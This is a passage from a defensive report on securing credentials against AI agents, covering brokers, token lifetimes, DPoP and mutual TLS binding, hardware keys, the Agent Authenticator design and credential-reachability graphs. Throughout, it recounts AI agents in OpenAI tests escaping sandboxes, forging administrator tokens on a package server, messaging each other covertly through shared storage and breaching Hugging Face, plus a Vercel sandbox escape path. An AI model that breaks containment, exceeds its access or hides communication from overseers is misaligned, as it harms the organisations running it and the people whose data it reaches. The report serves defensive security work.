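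On the same 10-point scale, Endor Labs' researcher rated the severity at 6.9 and Docker rated it at 5.6. They disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. For a broker, that harm should probably count, since preventing it is the product's main purpose.

#### The Vercel Sandbox filter

Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code in a virtual machine. A filter outside the machine screens network traffic and adds credentials to approved requests. On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR disclosed a way around the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that a specially made digital certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass information to it, while the filter detected only the connection to the approved server.

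AIR's co-founder told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Smalley's account does not suggest that the flaw exposes the credentials Vercel's filter adds, since these never enter the sandbox. The flaw could leak anything inside the sandbox, such as customer records or a real key a developer has put there. A list of allowed destinations cannot control what those destinations do with what they receive.

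Tuttle had written for Vercel two months earlier that one overlooked network path is enough to defeat a sandbox. One of the examples was an empty list of allowed destinations that lets everything through. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a similar bug in Anthropic's sandbox software, which did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy named no allowed domains. Anthropic has since patched it.

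The machine that runs the broker also has to be secure. In August 2026, when Vercel offered rewards for breaking its sandbox, it wrote that isolation fails if either the virtual machine or the network controls outside it fail. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that in October Vercel's chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. The researcher who found the flaw says it gives code inside a virtual machine full control of the host. An attacker with that control could presumably read the credentials that the filter adds on the host.

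#### One broker or many copies

Suppose a company keeps 40 secrets in 40 separate places, and each place has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year. The company will lose 0.8 secrets a year on average, and the chance of losing at least one is 55%. If it moves them all into one broker with the same 2% risk, the average loss stays the same, but thefts happen only about one year in 50 and each one takes all 40 secrets. Losing them together is worse because an attacker can combine them. A broker will also attract more effort from attackers than any single file.

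But companies rarely have just one copy of each secret. If each of the 40 secrets is stored in five places, and each place has a 2% yearly risk of theft, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting any particular secret, and the company loses almost four a year on average. The company can then lose fewer secrets with a broker, even if the broker is several times more likely to be breached than a single file. The calculation assumes that thefts of different copies are independent, but they may be less so, since a technique that finds one .env file will often find the next. A company gains from a broker only if it also deletes the old copies.

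A single broker can also stop every agent when it fails, which creates pressure to give an agent a real key until the broker works again. DataRobot advises refusing the request instead, because an exception made "just this once" ends the isolation.

Companies can reduce both risks by splitting the broker's work. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the gateway decides which requests to allow, but the credentials are on separate tool servers, each with its own account and few permissions. Someone who takes over the gateway can send requests to all the tool servers but does not get their keys. The cluster also still refuses an agent's request to shut a program down.

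## Short lifetimes and credentials tied to one machine

A broker keeps secrets away from the agent, but it still has to store them, and some programs cannot use a broker at all. Organisations can also make a stolen credential less useful by giving it an early expiry time and binding it to a private key on one machine, so that a thief would need that key as well to use the credential elsewhere.

### Scheduled rotation and credentials for one task

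Under scheduled rotation, a program uses the same secret for weeks or months until an administrator or a script replaces it. A company can instead have a service create a new credential for each task and set it to expire soon after the task should finish. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it for an average of 45 days if it changes every 90 days, but for 7.5 minutes if it lasts 15 minutes.

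Expiry works best against old, forgotten copies of credentials. OpenAI's agents found working credentials in a public dataset and in an archive of pasted text before they broke into Hugging Face. Tokens that lasted 15 minutes would almost certainly have expired before any agent found them, however fast it searched.

Short lifetimes also cause problems. A thousand agents working around the clock need about 11 new credentials a day with a 90-day lifetime, but 96,000 a day with a 15-minute lifetime. If the issuing service fails for 20 minutes, every agent with a 15-minute token has to stop. If one service's clock is five minutes fast, a 15-minute token lasts only 10 minutes there, and a five-minute token never works.

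GitGuardian's *Short-Lived Credentials in Agentic Systems* recommends creating credentials for each task, with a lifetime that depends on the kind of agent, how much access it has and how it runs. For an agent that works on one job for a long time, it suggests granting permissions in stages. Any remaining long-lived credentials should be exceptions with a clear owner and close monitoring. The paper lists failed renewals and clock differences among the practical problems. Keeping a permanent key in case renewal fails would bring back the kind of secret that short lifetimes were meant to remove.

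### How much an attacker can do before expiry

noze counts 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, the busiest day of the July intrusion, or an average of about 320 an hour. Multiplying that rate by a credential's lifetime gives a rough estimate of how many actions an attacker could take before the credential expires.

| Lifetime | Actions at 320 an hour |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 80 |
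| 1 hour | 320 |
| 24 hours | 7,677 |
| 90 days | 691,000 |

A human intruder who took one action every five minutes for eight hours a day would take 96 actions a day, or 8,640 in 90 days. At their average rate, the July agents would have taken that many in 27 hours. A company that accepts 90-day rotation against the human intruder would have to replace the secret about once a day to limit the agents to the same number of actions.

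The agent posted the worker's secrets on the agents' message board 26 minutes after they first leaked. A 15-minute token issued at the time of the leak would have expired 11 minutes before the agent shared it. A one-hour token would have had 34 minutes left, enough for about 180 actions at the average rate.

A token may already be partway through its life when a thief copies it. If the theft happens at a random moment, the chance that a token with lifetime T still works after a delay d is

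1 − d/T

as long as d is shorter than T. After 26 minutes, the chance is 57% for a one-hour token and 98% for a 24-hour token. It is zero for a 15-minute token, although the agent that found it could have used it immediately without sharing it.

These figures illustrate the effect of a credential's lifetime and do not predict the next attack. The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and a daily average does not show busy and quiet hours. The average also combines the work of about 700 agents that Wijk and colleagues found took part in the attack, and a different group could work much faster or slower. Most of the July actions achieved nothing, but a single action can be enough to copy a database. Attackers who know that tokens last 15 minutes can write a program that uses each token within seconds.

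Other intervals from July were much longer than 26 minutes. The next table assumes that each credential was new when it was stolen.

| Stolen credential and later use | Time since theft | One-hour lifetime | 24-hour lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's secrets, posted for other agents | 26 minutes | Still valid | Still valid |
| Database password, used to log in | Over 15 hours | Expired | Still valid |
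| Private network key, used from an outside sandbox | Almost 27 hours | Expired | Expired |
| Source code key, used to download repositories | About 29 hours | Expired | Expired |

The agents did not always wait this long. According to noze, they had used the private network key earlier, from inside Hugging Face, about an hour after the theft.

The table also makes daily replacement look more effective than it would have been. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents again collected a private key for the code repositories at 16:18 on 12 July, eight and a half hours before they downloaded the source code. Even if Hugging Face had replaced the key every day, the agents could have used the newer copy.

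### When the attacker can get a new credential

A program that runs without a person has to renew its own credentials, and malicious code in the same execution environment can usually make the same request. When a token expires, the attacker has to request another, which is a minor inconvenience for an AI agent because it can repeat the request without tiring.

The machine credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face's workers were already temporary, but the agents' script on each worker checked for new commands every five seconds. Even if the credentials had lasted only five minutes, the agents could have used the script to get new ones as soon as the old ones expired.

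If an attacker controls the environment for a time A and each credential lasts for a time T, the attacker has access for up to A + T. The July agents spent about 60 hours inside Hugging Face. Their access could have lasted another 15 minutes with 15-minute tokens, or another three months with 90-day secrets that nobody cancelled. Shortening T therefore limits how long access continues after defenders remove the intruder, while A depends on how soon they notice the intrusion.

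This calculation assumes that an attacker cannot exchange a short-lived credential for a longer-lived one. In July, the agents used temporary machine credentials to request 24-hour tokens, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. OpenAI's own package server issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year, though the agents failed to turn these into administrator access. An issuing service should limit the lifetime of everything a caller can obtain with a short-lived token, including other tokens. An attacker who steals an issuing key can bypass that limit by creating credentials directly.

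### A signature on every request

A bound credential relies on a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them but not create them. The client, which is the program that makes requests, keeps the private key and never sends it.

One way to use such a pair is DPoP, an internet standard (RFC 9449). It extends OAuth, a widely used system in which an authorization server issues access tokens that other services accept. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out the following steps.

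1. The client asks the authorization server for a token. It attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes its public key.
2. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token tied to that public key. It can put a fingerprint of the key in the token itself.
3. When the client wants to use a service, it signs a new proof for that request. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
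4. The client sends the request with both the token and the proof.
5. The service checks the signature and the time, and confirms that the proof matches the request. It also checks that the same public key appears in the proof and in the token's record. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

A thief who copies only the token cannot create the proof. A thief who also copies one proof can do little with it, because it works only for the same type of request to the same address, and services should accept it for only seconds or minutes. A service can also remember each proof's unique number and reject it if it appears again. Fett and colleagues say this may be impractical when several servers answer at the same address without sharing their records.

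#### Proofs made in advance

Someone who controls the client can sign proofs dated in the future and take them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. An agent could do the same on a larger scale, since one proof for every minute of the next day requires only 1,440 signatures.

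A service can prevent this by issuing a nonce, an unpredictable value that the client must include in its proofs. Nobody can sign a valid proof before the service issues the nonce. The service must reject any proof without one, or an attacker could leave it out.

Each proof for using a service contains the fingerprint of one access token, so stockpiled proofs become useless when that token expires. Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived access tokens for services that do not use nonces.

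#### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof covers the type of request and the main part of the address, but not the request's body or any search terms at the end of the address. The standard leaves these out to keep DPoP simple and relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. If a request for customer records gives the number of records in its body, the same proof would be valid for one record or 5,000. DPoP establishes who has the key but doesn't check whether the request is sensible.

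A credential broker that replaces a placeholder with the real token must also create the proof. If the agent's software signed the proof for the placeholder, the fingerprint would not match the real token. The broker must therefore hold the private key or be able to use it.

Many services that agents use cannot adopt DPoP soon. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. It found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which DPoP requires.

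### Mutual TLS and keys in hardware

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate and showing that it has the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity this way during connection setup.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to bind access tokens to the client's certificate. The authorization server records a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, or keeps it where other services can look it up. When a client presents the token, the service compares this fingerprint with the certificate on the connection and rejects the request if they differ.

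With mutual TLS, the client proves once per connection that it has the key, instead of signing each request. The connection protects everything sent over it, including the body that DPoP leaves unsigned. But Fett and colleagues consider client certificates awkward for people using web browsers, which is one reason they developed DPoP. Campbell and colleagues also note that a service has to decide, before it sees the token, whether to demand a certificate, so it may need a separate address for clients that use bound tokens.

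Both methods leave one secret on the client, the private key. If the client stores it in an ordinary file, a thief can copy the key and the token and use them anywhere. A stronger design creates the key inside dedicated hardware, such as the Trusted Platform Module found in many computers or Apple's Secure Enclave. The hardware signs messages for software but does not release the key.

For a remote attacker, copying a key goes from tedious to nearly impossible when the hardware holding it has no command to export it. Even a million attempts would not help, although a flaw in the hardware could still expose the key. According to Delinea, the agents used Hugging Face's machine credentials from two outside hosting providers in July. If those credentials had required signatures from a key in the original machine, the copies would have failed there. The agents would have had to send their requests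 through that machine or have it sign them.

### Proof of what is running

A program also has to prove its identity when it asks for its first token. If it does this with a password in a file, an attacker who steals the password can use it to request tokens. Workload identity replaces the stored secret with evidence about the running program.

Typically, the cloud platform that starts the program gives it a signed statement naming the program and the account it runs under. The program shows this statement to another service, which checks the platform's signature and its own rules, then issues a short-lived credential. The nightly report program from the first example could access its database this way, with no password in its .env file. Tailscale would have preferred a similar method for Hugging Face's test machines, instead of the stored key that the agents used to join the private network.

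Each identity must belong to a specific program. In July, the cloud's metadata service gave code in Hugging Face's workers the whole machine's credentials. Giving each program its own identity would have left the agents with only the worker's permissions.

Even a precise identity does not show whether someone has manipulated the program. If planted text causes an agent to request a token, the platform will correctly confirm that the right agent made the request. *Agent Authenticator* adds that workload identity systems don't include a role for a human approver and are poorly suited to developers' laptops.

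Remote attestation provides stronger evidence. The hardware measures the software that has started, for example by calculating its fingerprint, and signs the result. A separate verifier releases keys only if the measurement matches an approved value, so an attacker who altered the program's files before it started gets no keys. But an approved program with a flaw still matches the approved value, and so does an approved agent that has read a malicious email.

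### Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November 2026, combines most of these methods. It is based on the passkey, which people use to log in to websites. Each site has its own key pair, and the browser determines which site a key works for, so a user cannot give it to a fake site by mistake. Agents cannot use ordinary passkeys on their own, because every login requires a person to do something, such as touch a sensor.

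#### How it handles a request

The design treats the agent and everything it starts as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware. The runtime, which launches the agent and controls its network connections, takes the service's address from the live connection. The agent can request an action, but it cannot choose the address in the signed message.

A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent makes a request, the authenticator checks it against the mandate and signs it if the mandate allows it. The service checks the signature, the mandate and the address, then issues a short-lived token bound with DPoP.

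For a high-risk action, the authenticator sends the exact details to the person's device, and the person's signature covers only that action. This works the same way whether the agent runs on the person's laptop or in the cloud.

Each signed message also contains a counter that must increase. If a service receives a number that is not higher than the last one, it treats the credential as cloned and revokes it.

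The keys have very different lifetimes.

| Key | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's passkey | With the person who approves | Long-lived |
| Authenticator's identity key | Secure hardware | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent's key for one service | Secure hardware | One task in the cloud; on a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key |
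| Key that signs the record of actions | Secure hardware | The authenticator replaces it at intervals |

A long lifetime is less dangerous for a key that nobody can copy, so the design uses its shortest lifetimes for access tokens and cloud agents. If a job moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key with the same or narrower permissions, and the old key stays on the laptop.

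Services can require a minimum level of protection for an agent's keys. At level 0, the keys are only in software. At level 1, they are in the system's built-in key store, without hardware isolation. At level 2, they are in dedicated hardware, but other software on the machine can still interfere with the agent. Level 3 also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. A company might require level 2 and human approval before an agent publishes software.

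#### The attackers it considers

*Agent Authenticator* analyses four attackers.

| Attacker | Intended protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plants text that the agent reads | The agent has no private key or long-lived token to reveal, and cannot log in to services without a registered key | The attacker can misuse services and actions that the mandate allows |
| Runs malicious code under the same user account | The code cannot copy the keys, and the authenticator refuses processes outside the group it launched | Some operating systems cannot reliably identify which process is asking |
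| Runs a server that the agent contacts | A captured signature does not work at another service or a second time | The protection depends on the runtime reporting the true address |
| Alters the software of a cloud machine | The system withholds keys from software with the wrong measurement | The protection depends on the hardware maker's measurements |

Agents that write software often install packages written by strangers. If a package is malicious, its code would probably pass the check on processes because it starts as one of the agent's own processes. The mandate and the human approvals would then have to limit the damage.

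The analysis excludes attackers with administrator or kernel rights on a developer's machine, physical attacks on the hardware, a compromised company login system, and people who knowingly approve something harmful. The first exclusion matters most here. Claude Mythos Preview gained such rights in Anthropic's Linux tests, and the July agents gained full control of a Hugging Face machine within four hours of running their first command. An attacker with these rights still could not copy the keys from sound hardware, but could defeat the process check and request signatures from the hardware.

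#### No test results yet

Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed or security. *Agent Authenticator* instead estimates that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. These estimates are judgements based on reports of the incidents.

The estimates are more convincing for copied secrets. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The proposed design would have left no credentials on disk to collect. The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing tokens that worked from any machine and used them to spread through other packages. Bound keys would have stopped it from using the tokens elsewhere, and a person would have had to approve each new publication.

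Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For those that do not, the authenticator can get an ordinary token through a broker, but this protection is weaker, and the design records it at level 1 or below. A planned next step is to build versions for Linux, macOS and one cloud system with hardware isolation.

### Using a bound key without copying it

An attacker who controls the machine that holds a key can use the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues warn that such an attacker can keep creating valid DPoP proofs as long as the client is online. The attacker can also send the proofs and the token to another computer and make the requests from there. The word "bound" can therefore be misleading, since signatures made with the key can be used elsewhere even if the key never leaves the machine.

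This would probably not have slowed the July agents much. At 320 actions an hour, they needed at most one signature every 11 seconds on average. Their script on Hugging Face's workers already fetched commands every five seconds and could have returned several signatures each time.

Malicious code that can start a new login without the user noticing can also supply the attacker's own public key and receive a token tied to it. The attacker can then use the token from anywhere, even when the client is offline. DPoP can tie a login to the client's key from the beginning, which prevents an attacker from swapping in another key partway through, but it does not prevent a login that the attacker starts. *Agent Authenticator* makes this attack harder by requiring evidence about the hardware and a person's signature before a service accepts a new key.

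Tying a credential to one machine does not stop an organisation's own agent from misusing it, because the agent already runs on that machine. If an email persuades a support agent to send out customer records, the agent's requests will carry valid signatures from the proper key. A five-minute lifetime does not help either if the agent can send the records in less time.

Binding a credential to one machine makes it easier to end an attack. In July, agents kept using stolen keys after the agents that found them were gone, and left stolen files in public places where strangers could download them. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If the stolen tokens had required a key locked in Hugging Face's hardware, strangers could not have used the copies. Hugging Face could also have ended the agents' use of the tokens by removing the agents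 from its machines, without first finding every copy.

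## Limiting what each credential opens, and guarding the keys that issue others

Binding a credential to one machine limits where a thief can use it but not what it opens, which often includes other credentials. Reviewers who rate credentials one at a time will rate a token as harmless if it can only read a build log, even when that log contains an administrator's password.

### Credentials as a graph

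An organisation can draw its credentials as a graph, with an arrow from one credential to another whenever the holder of the first can read the second. The search for what an attacker can reach begins with the credentials the attacker holds. It adds every credential that these can read, then every credential that the new ones can read, and stops when a round adds nothing. If H is the starting set and read(c) is the set of credentials that the holder of c can read, then

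R₀ = H

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus read(c) for every c in Rₙ

and the search ends when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ.

Suppose a small software company has six credentials.

| Credential | Other credentials its holder can read |
|---|---|
| Test token, used by automated tests | Package password, deployment token |
| Package password | None |
| Deployment token, used to release software | Database password, backup key |
| Database password | None |
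| Backup key | Issuing key, because the backups contain a copy |
| Issuing key, which signs login tokens | None |

An attacker steals the test token. In the first round, the attacker gains the package password and the deployment token, in the second the database password and the backup key, and in the third the issuing key. The attacker now has all six credentials, although the test token looked unimportant.

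The tests need the package password but not the deployment token. An engineer gave them access to the token years ago for a single check, and nobody revoked that access. The next table shows the result of removing each permission by itself.

| Permission removed | Credentials the attacker can reach |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Test token reads package password | 5 |
| Test token reads deployment token | 2 |
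| Deployment token reads database password | 5 |
| Deployment token reads backup key | 4 |
| Backup key reads issuing key | 5 |

Removing the tests' access to the deployment token would leave the attacker with two credentials, the same number as removing the other four permissions together. This count treats all credentials as equally valuable, though. Taking the issuing key out of the backups only reduces the total from six to five, but it protects the credential with which the attacker would do the most damage.

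Some arrows start from two credentials. An outsider needed both the private network key and the repository key to download Hugging Face's source code. The search can handle such pairs by adding the target only when the attacker has both. If the company encrypted its backups with a second key, and none of the six credentials gave access to that key, the attacker would never get the issuing key.

The starting set of credentials should reflect how attackers are likely to get in. For a program that processes strangers' files, a reasonable starting set is every credential the program holds. The organisation controls how many that is, but Delinea thinks most organisations have never counted them.

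### Paths that nobody has noticed

Suppose the company removes the tests' access to the deployment token, but an old copy of the token is still on the package server, where anyone with the package password can read it. The attacker can still reach all six credentials with one extra step. Removing a permission helps only if the company also closes every other path to the same credential.

A human intruder might well miss the old copy. Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step the intruder finds 50 leads, only one of which continues the path. An intruder who tries five random leads at each step has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the end. A group of agents that tries every lead will get there in at most 150 tries. Real intruders don't pick at random, so they would do better than one in 1,000 on obvious paths, but probably worse on strange ones, because they have learned to skip leads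 that look unlikely.

According to Delinea, finding a sequence of weaknesses that an attacker could combine used to take a lot of work, because each weakness belonged to a different team that had accepted it without seeing the others. Companies could therefore leave many unusual paths open without much risk. Delinea recommends asking what a weakness combines with instead of whether it is dangerous by itself.

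Defenders can look up permissions that an attacker has to discover by trial and error. A thousand credentials have 999,000 possible directed links between them, and an ordinary computer can search a graph of that size in seconds. Listing the links is harder, because permission records omit tokens copied into logs and undiscovered software flaws. The calculated set is therefore a minimum, and an attacker may be able to reach more.

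### One connector and one refused request

The July intrusion includes both a credential with far too many arrows and one with very few.

OpenAI says an agent used a worker's own token to read the secret for Hugging Face's cluster connector, then used that secret to list about 54 cluster destinations. A review of the worker's token alone would have found an account for processing datasets, but not the path from it through the connector to dozens of clusters.

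Delinea adds that a single request to the connector returned the full list of clusters, with the address and certificate of each. A newly connected client had no obvious need for all of this. noze blames the connector's unlimited rights on a provisioning error from years earlier, and considers that one line of configuration more useful to the agents than any of the unknown software flaws they used. Datadog Security Labs' *Principals with cluster-admin access to Kubernetes* advises against giving any user or program this level of access.

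The other credential belonged to a worker's machine. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials that identified it to the cluster as that machine. It could read the cluster's records about the machine and about the group of containers it had come from. The cluster denied its requests for broader listings and for stored secrets.

The refusals show that the agent lacked those direct permissions, but an indirect route still existed. Other agents with the same kind of machine credentials had got the cluster to issue tokens for a storage component with more rights. OpenAI does not report that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried this. Delinea observes that when companies list who can create identities, they rarely include permission to request tokens, although that permission can be as valuable as a password.

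Other limits also held. Delinea counts 84 refused operations against the credential store and the cluster's keys. The machine's permissions blocked every cloud command that would have changed something, and two attempts to reach the main production database timed out because it accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses. The blocked cloud commands are weaker evidence, because the agents sent the destructive ones in a mode that only checks whether they would work. Delinea sells access controls, but its main point seems right: these limits worked during the attack without anyone having to notice it, whereas Hugging Face's alerts failed to reach the staff on call.

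OpenAI's own network had similar faults. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a central secret store, including keys belonging to the package server and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, quotes an OpenAI presentation that attributes part of the agents' progress to "over-permissioning of specific service accounts". A secret store keeps passwords out of code, but an attacker who controls an account that can read the whole store can get every secret in it.

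### Least privilege in practice

Excessive permissions usually start as a way to save time. Geerling's *Everyone might be a cluster-admin in your Kubernetes cluster* describes people who wanted an automation tool to manage a cluster and gave a default account unlimited rights because that was easier than working out the exact permissions. Others installed a new tool without examining its instructions, which in one case gave unlimited rights to every program in the cluster's default area.

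Setting exact permissions for thousands of programs is slow, and a mistake can stop a program from working. The graph helps a company choose which permissions to remove first. The company can begin with accounts that have unlimited rights, as noze suggests, and ask why each one needs them. It can then look for single permissions whose removal would cut off many credentials, as in the example. Some of these will be unused, and removing those has almost no downside.

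The search also has to include permissions that do not directly grant access to secrets. At Hugging Face, the agents used the storage component's right to start containers to take control of a machine, and then of the secrets available to it. An account that may start containers can therefore lead to many secrets even if it has no permission to read them.

Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* describes another hidden arrow, in a tool called Config Connector. The tool lets developers create Google Cloud resources through Kubernetes without Google credentials, so the company manages one account instead of dozens. But the tool uses this account for every request, no matter who made it. If the account has rights across the whole organisation, a user with limited access to one cluster can exercise those rights indirectly, which is another case of the confused deputy. The graph should include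 an arrow wherever someone can get a service to use a credential, even if nobody can read the credential.

Careful limits on one identity do little good if an intruder can reach another identity without them. In a 2023 attack on an unnamed company, the intruder used a Kubernetes cluster to get temporary cloud credentials and began exploring the company's other systems. According to Dark Reading, the attack achieved less than it might have because the company had properly limited the stolen identity. But The Stack, describing what appears to be the same attack, reported that a role meant to read a single storage area could read everything in the account, which helped the intruder find and steal proprietary software. Unneeded permissions on a second account also let the intruder switch off some of the logs.

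### How agents took over OpenAI's package server

An issuing key opens more than any other credential, because its holder can create new ones. Services that accept signed tokens normally check only the signature and the contents, so a token that a thief signs with the real key passes. A service could also check each token against a list of those the issuer had really created, but the lookup would slow every request, and avoiding such lookups is one of the main reasons for using signed tokens. Delinea calls an issuing key a "credential factory" and says, slightly too strongly, that replacing a stolen one is the only remedy.

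OpenAI lost control of an issuing key during the events of July. The key belonged to Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to agents in sandboxes. JFrog makes Artifactory, and OpenAI ran its own copy.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a low-privilege Artifactory credential that allowed more than they needed. In May, agents used it to send each other messages by writing files, without exploiting any flaw.

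On 26 June, agents found a previously unknown flaw in an old endpoint, a server address that accepted requests to renew tokens. They sent it a request based on the shared credential, and it returned a valid administrator token. Within 13 minutes they used the token to create an administrator account, and nine minutes later they created another. Both accounts would have kept working after the token expired.

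OpenAI had an early chance to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to send messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Responders found the unauthorised access only after the agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. They took the server offline on 5 July, nine days after the agents first became administrators.

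OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable addresses. This closed the first route.

On 13 July, the agents used a different unknown flaw to run code on the server itself, where they could read its signing key. They used the key to sign their own administrator token, which the server accepted. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

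Agents also left the encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for creating tokens in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents in another test run found this material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents were running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's Astra. They decrypted the key, created a new administrator token and regained control of the server, without needing to find a new flaw or contact the agents that had stolen the key. OpenAI points out that agents that can create new administrator credentials at any time do not need to leave malicious software running.

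Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees the incident as a familiar failure of isolation. OpenAI separated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one shared server that had network access. The graph supports this view, because almost every path ran through Artifactory. This design would have been bad with human attackers too, but a shared server is much more dangerous when hundreds of agents can examine it and tell each other what they find.

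### What would have stopped each step

The agents became administrators in two ways. On 26 June, the server signed a token for them even though they didn't have the signing key. On 13 July, they copied the key and signed a token themselves. A rule that prevents one of these methods may not prevent the other. The following judgements are based on OpenAI's description of the events.

| Rule | 26 June: server issues an administrator token | 13 July: agents copy the signing key | 19 July: another run reuses the key |
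|---|---|---|---|
| Give each workload its own credential | Makes it easier to trace and cut off | Little effect | Little effect |
| Remove old endpoints | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Keep the key in hardware or a separate service | No effect unless the service checks what it signs | Prevents copying | Prevents it |
| Replace the key after a breach | No effect | No effect | Prevents it, if someone has noticed the theft |

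Separate credentials would probably not have prevented the June takeover, because each agent would still have had a valid low-privilege credential to start from. But they would have let OpenAI see which run was responsible and block only that one. Workloads that share a credential look the same in the log, and cancelling the credential interrupts all of them. Workloads that do not need a credential should not have one, and the rebuilt server stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads.

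Old endpoints are easy to remove. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it could have blocked an address that its workloads had no reason to use, as it did afterwards. An endpoint that issues tokens deserves particular suspicion because a mistake there gives the attacker a credential, not just data. Blocking the endpoint would not have made the software secure, since the release notes for an updated version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026). A company should assume that agents may eventually run code on such a server and should keep the key that issues credentials somewhere else.

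### Signing without handing over the key

Delinea recommends that programs call a signing service instead of holding the signing key themselves. The key can be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs data but does not release the key, or in a separate service with its own small set of permissions. Agents that took over the package server would then have found no key to copy or to leave behind for the run on 19 July.

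If a signing service signs whatever the package server sends, an attacker who controls that server can still obtain an administrator token. Hugging Face's cluster had this weakness when it issued tokens for the storage component, and OpenAI's old endpoint had a similar one in June.

The signing service therefore has to check the contents of each token before signing it. Suppose a package server needs to give workloads tokens for downloading packages. The signing service could sign only download tokens for that server, each short-lived and limited to one named workload. An attacker who controlled the package server could then get any number of download tokens but no administrator token. A person could approve the rare administrator tokens through a separate system that the package server cannot reach.

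Such a service should also record every signature. If a token is missing from the record, someone has copied the key or bypassed the service. The record has to be kept where the package server cannot change it, or an attacker could add the missing entries.

These checks offer little protection if the attacker can change the rules. In the graph, an administrator who can add "administrator" to the list of permitted token types is almost as powerful as the issuing key, so the search should treat that account's credentials as leading to every token the service could create.

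### Replacing an issuing key

In a planned replacement, the company creates a new key, tells every service to accept signatures from both the old and new keys, and starts signing with the new one. When the last token signed with the old key has expired, the services stop accepting that key. If tokens last 15 minutes, this takes little more than 15 minutes. If they last a year, like the anonymous tokens from OpenAI's server, the company has to accept the old key for a year or break tokens still in use.

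After an issuing key is stolen, the company has to cancel it at once rather than phase it out, because the thief can create valid tokens for as long as any service accepts it. Every program with a token issued under the old key must then get a new one. Delinea believes this disruption is why companies put off replacing issuing keys. Short token lifetimes make replacement easier because the programs already renew their tokens often.

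OpenAI could not have followed this rule on 13 July, because it did not detect the suspicious activity until the 19th. It knew about the first takeover by 5 July, but a new key made that day would have been on the rebuilt server, where the agents could have stolen it on the 13th. Replacing a key after a breach works only if someone notices the breach. Otherwise, a company has to keep the key out of reach or replace it so often that a stolen copy soon stops working. A key replaced every day would have been useless to the run that found it six days later.

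Replacing a stolen key does not undo what an attacker did with it. For example, an administrator account created with a forged token still works after the token becomes invalid. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The company also has to replace any key that protects the issuing key. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included Artifactory's master key. If OpenAI had encrypted a new signing key with the old master key, an attacker who obtained the encrypted copy could probably have decrypted it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment.

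A company can use the graph to work out how much else to replace. The search starts from what the thief is known to have had and lists everything the thief could have reached. When the records are poor or the permissions very broad, the list can include almost everything. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one of its main clusters from scratch.

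Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys in July, which was expensive but made the remaining copies harmless. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation published in September, found copies in web links that had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had not known about that list of links, but none of the keys in it still worked.

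## Finding leaks, setting decoys and revoking access

Most leaked credentials remain usable for much longer than the keys Hugging Face revoked in July. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

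### How scanners find secrets

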